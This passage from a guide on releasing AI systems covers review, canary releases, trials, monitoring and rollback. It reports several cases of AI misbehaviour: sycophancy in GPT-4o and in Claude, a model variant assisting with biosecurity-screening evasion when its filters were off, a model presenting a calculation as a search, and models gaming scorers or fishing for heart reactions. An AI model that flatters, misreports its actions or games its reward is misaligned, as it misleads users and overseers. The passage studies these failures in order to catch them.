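Published accounts overrepresent the bad changes that pass review. When review stops a bad change, customers never see the problem and the company has little reason to write about it. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but its long account is about the one that went wrong. Readers who know only such accounts will underestimate how well review works.

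Some cases in which review caught a problem do become public. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening when OpenAI had switched off the separate filters around the model. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Every variant refused these requests when the production filters were on, so the fault might never have reached a user, but the review still led OpenAI to fix a weakness in one layer of protection before launch. Mowshowitz also relays that OpenAI changed when both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests, after seeing that the models had become less resistant to attempts to get around their safety training.

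The sample is also biased the other way, because companies can't publish failures that nobody notices. GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant that OpenAI saw the problem within days. A milder version might have lasted for months, particularly if it affected only some subjects. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Both topics were exceptions to the general pattern, so an average over all topics would hide much of the sycophancy in them.

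Published accounts can show that a kind of failure happens and how, but not how often review fails to stop bad changes. Suppose one company makes 20 bad changes in a year and its review stops 16, while another makes five and its review stops one. Each releases four bad changes. If users notice two of the four at each company, and each company explains one, the public record is the same for both, even though the first company's review stopped 80% of bad changes and the second's stopped 20%.

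The retailer can better estimate how often its reviews reach the wrong decision by using its own records. It could record every rejected change with the reason, have someone check whether the rejection was right, and recheck a random sample of approved changes after three months. The sample should be random because complaints reveal only the faults that customers recognise, and a customer who is wrongly told she can't return her headphones may believe it.

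## What can staged release and rollback catch after approval?

Some bad changes will get through any review, so a careful company gives a new version to a few customers first and keeps the old one ready. The invented retailer could use all of these methods on one change:

| Method | How it works | What it adds to offline tests | What it exposes customers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | the new version answers copies of live messages, but customers see only the old version's replies | real wording, message lengths and server load | no bad replies, though a second system handles their data |
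| Canary release | a small share of customers get the new version | customers' reactions and the real effects of tools | every fault, for that share |
| Randomised trial | chance decides which customers get which version | whether the new version serves customers better | every fault, often for a larger group |
| Soak period | the release stays at one stage for a fixed time | faults that take time to appear | every fault, for as long as the wait lasts |

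### Shadow runs and replays

A shadow run tests the new version under real server loads and message lengths, which a fixed set of test prompts doesn't do, as *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) points out. Both versions also answer the same messages, so the retailer can compare the results in pairs and needs fewer conversations to detect a decline.

However, the customer responds only to the old version. If the new one asks whether the headphones are faulty, nobody answers, and the rest of the conversation goes untested. The shadow version also can't have working tools, or customers would get two refunds. Even harmless lookups can distort the measurements. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on release practice, warns that if both versions share a cache of recent results, the copied traffic makes the system look faster than it is.

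Replaying saved conversations, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, has similar strengths and limits. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecasts from such replays with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a fault with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast at 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For faults whose rate had changed substantially, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that the replay beat one simpler forecast in 8 of 11 cases and another in 4 of 4. These results are promising, but the sample is small.

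The replays would also have revealed a fault nobody had written a test for, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator and presented the calculation as a search. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure faults rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, or to predict how people will use a new feature.

Replaying one day of the retailer's traffic would cover 100,000 conversations without harming anyone. A harm that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations would appear about ten times, provided it shows up in a single reply and the grader recognises it.

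### A canary for the support assistant

Suppose the retailer gives version 43 to 10% of its customers, which means 10,000 conversations a day, and the new version leaves out a safety warning in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The chance that this doesn't happen in three days is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so staff who detect every instance have a 95% chance of seeing at least one in that time. In practice, staff will miss some, because few customers know that a warning is missing. If monitoring catches 30% of instances, the retailer needs about ten days for the same 95% chance.

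| Share of traffic | Time for a 95% chance, all instances detected | Time if monitoring detects 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 days | 100 days |
| 10% | 3 days | 10 days |
| 50% | 14 hours | 2 days |
| 100% | 7 hours | 1 day |

Commey suggests giving a prompt change to 5 to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. At a 30% detection rate, the retailer would then have only a 14 to 45% chance of noticing the missing warning. A short canary release is better suited to common faults. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes the purpose of canaries as finding obvious harm, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and says the sample is too small to show subtle changes.

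A canary that reaches 10% of customers limits the harm done after a fault is first detected. If a complaint takes two days to reach an engineer, a full release harms another 20 customers in that time, and the canary harms two. The canary does not reduce the number of customers harmed by the time of the first detection. If each case of harm has a 30% chance of being detected, that number averages 3.3 for both the canary and a full release. The benefit is much larger for common faults. If one reply in five is wrong, a full release gives 20,000 customers a day a wrong answer, compared with 2,000 in the canary.

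The retailer has to record results separately for each version. In Google's example, a canary on 5% of traffic fails 20% of the time, but this adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate, which staff could easily miss. Separate records also help show whether a fault is new. If the old version left out the warning as often as the new one, monitoring should catch about 27 cases among the other customers in ten days.

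The old and new versions should run at the same time, because this week's customers may differ from last week's. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds that the change in traffic may have made the new version worse, as when a product recall fills the fine-tuning data with refund chats. Each customer should also stay on one version, because otherwise a confusing reply from the new version could prompt a question that the old version has to answer.

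Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. With 30 prompt changes a quarter, the retailer would need 300 days to give each change a ten-day canary. It could combine several changes in one release, but then a fault would be harder to trace to a single change. It makes more sense to reserve long canaries for changes that affect refunds or safety and give the others a day or two.

Even ten days is too short for some faults. If an application wrongly tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat, she may not learn that the limit is 30 until a shop turns her away on day 45. A soak period of two months would catch this, but few companies would wait that long for a prompt edit. Other faults appear only in particular situations, such as the hour's break that triggered Claude Code's reasoning bug.

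According to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. That figure is for ordinary software, where a fault often causes a crash or an error message. A wrong answer about returns causes neither, so the retailer needs other ways to detect it.

### Why customers may prefer the worse version

A randomised trial can show that an offline score was misleading. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such trials of Meta's chatbots for entertainment and companionship. The trials usually lasted a week, with 10% of traffic in each group. One version looked unusually good before its trial, because an automatic scorer rated its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users. But in the trial, the number of people using the chatbot hardly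 changed, and a measure of how much they used it fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the model to the scorer. The scorer's preference rate on prompts from inside the company was only 43.7%, which could have been a warning. They now treat rates above 65% as suspicious, though the evidence for that limit comes largely from this one failure.

Trials like these measure engagement, which can be a poor guide to quality. Customers with a quick, correct answer leave, while those who got a confusing one may send five more messages. Ratings have a different problem. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's assistant to attract more heart reactions and tested them on live users:

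| | Ordinary version | Some weight on hearts | More weight on hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores came from a model trained on expert judgements. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't ending the conversation. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart. Han and colleagues also treated every message as independent, although one person can send many, so the 9.7% rise is less certain than they report.

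People also rate flattery highly when it affects their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. Those whose chatbot flattered them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet across this and two related experiments, people rated the flattering replies as higher in quality and trusted the flattering chatbot more.

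The timing of a rating matters too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that Claude conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than average. According to Anthropic, the ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or sent messages it had drafted, but users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. People who leave ratings may not be typical, but the pattern should worry any company that asks for a rating at the end of a chat. The retailer's customers, for example, will probably give a better rating when they are wrongly told they can return an item than when they are correctly told they can't.

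### Signals to watch instead

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | faults that customers notice | few people complain, and mostly about serious faults |
| Corrections, such as "that's not what I asked" | misunderstandings, within minutes | customers can't correct a mistake they don't recognise |
| Handovers to staff | questions the assistant can't settle | an assistant that is confidently wrong hands over fewer |
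| Tool use, such as refunds issued | changes in what the assistant does | a change may be an improvement |
| Promises that staff later overturn | wrong answers that pleased the customer | the evidence arrives late |
| Expert review of random conversations | faults that nobody reported | it is slow and misses rare faults |

Tool use is especially useful to monitor because the application records it for every conversation. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists an abnormal pattern of tool calls as a possible trigger for a rollback. If the share of conversations with a refund rises from 2% to 3%, the canary's daily count rises from about 200 to 300. Chance would rarely move the count by more than 30, so the increase would be visible within a day. Staff would then need to read some of the refund conversations to learn whether customers were owed the money.

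Experts make that judgement by reviewing conversations. Reading 200 conversations at two minutes each takes almost seven hours. Even if all 200 are fine, up to about 1.5% of all conversations could still contain a serious mistake, so reviewers should read extra conversations about refunds and safety. They should not know which version produced each reply.

As with offline tests, the retailer should decide in advance which results will stop the release. Otherwise, someone who wants the release to go ahead can explain away each bad result.

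### What a rollback can restore

| Component | What the retailer needs | What may remain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the earlier template and the values that went into it | open conversations still contain the bad replies, and the model rereads them |
| Retrieval index | the old snapshot and its search settings | outdated documents return |
| Fine-tuned model | the old weights | the provider may no longer run the model |
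| Stored memories | a record of which version wrote each one | the old version uses false notes from the new one |
| Sent messages | a list of the recipients | customers may have relied on them |
| Completed actions | a log of every refund and cancellation | the money may be gone |

A prompt is usually the quickest component to replace. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt in one night but took about a day to restore the earlier model. The speed of a rollback also depends on preparation. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform for security filters that runs several versions side by side and never alters one after deployment, so rolling back only requires sending requests to the earlier version. Google notes that running a complete second copy of a system doubles the cost.

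Restoring one component can create a combination that nobody has tested. If the retailer brings back the old prompt but keeps the new model, customers get a system that is neither the baseline nor the candidate. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore recommends rolling back the whole set of components that depend on one another. The retailer's manifest lists that set, but someone also has to keep every listed item available.

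A rollback also removes the release's improvements. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending some free users' questions to slower, more capable models, reportedly because the waits had reduced daily use. The same system had sent conversations showing signs of distress to models designed to handle them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI said the replacement model did better on safety tests. The retailer should check which fixes a rollback would undo before carrying it out.

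A rollback can't unsend a message or recover a refund. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) describes holding an AI system's changes and deletions in a queue until a person approves them. During a canary release, the retailer could hold each refund for 24 hours so that staff can cancel incorrect ones if the release fails. This would make customers wait a day longer for their money.

### Rehearsing a rollback

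*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, recommends that teams test their monitoring and rollback before full deployment. The following rehearsal at the retailer is a hypothetical example.

In a rehearsal on a quiet morning, an engineer gives a faulty version to 20 staff accounts. The version misstates the returns deadline, saves the wrong deadline in customers' notes and searches a new index. The colleague on duty knows only that the rehearsal will happen some time that week.

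1. The monitoring program raises an alert after 25 minutes.
2. The colleague restores the old prompt in four minutes and confirms its fingerprint in the log of assembled prompts.
3. The old index takes three hours, because someone had moved the snapshot to slow storage.
4. Nobody can list the false notes, because the application doesn't record which version wrote them.
5. The support manager drafts a correction for the affected accounts but finds no approved way to send it.

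At full traffic, 12,500 conversations would use the wrong index in three hours. The retailer keeps the last two snapshots ready to use, adds a version number to every note, and approves a way to send corrections. It then repeats the exercise because the new arrangements could fail too.

### Turning an incident into a test case

Suppose the team finds during the canary release that version 43 gave a parent instructions for using a cleaning spray but left out the warning about babies. An engineer retrieves the assembled prompt, the documents and the tool responses from the log, and replaces the personal details. A product safety expert writes down what a correct reply must contain. The team then runs this test case several times on both versions. If version 43 passes every time, the test case has not reproduced the fault, perhaps because an earlier message is missing.

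Descript, which makes video-editing software, builds replayable tests from real customer projects. Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) report in *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* that the company uses signs of customer dissatisfaction to guide this work and can test a new model in under six hours. Zapier, which lets people without technical training build agents, also turns failures into tests. But Wilinski and Balocco (2025) warn in *Turning Fails into Features* that narrow tests can mislead a team choosing between models, and they leave the final decision to trials with real users.

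A new test case mainly protects against the same fault coming back. Suppose the retailer has 40 incidents in a year and 10 of them repeat earlier ones. Perfect tests for every past incident would have prevented those 10 but not the other 30. The team can catch more faults by testing for the cause as well as the original example. If version 43 dropped the warning because it shortened a long safety sheet, the expert can write cases for paint, batteries and medicines, whose sheets are just as long. Those cases still won't catch unrelated faults, such as recommending the wrong size of car seat.
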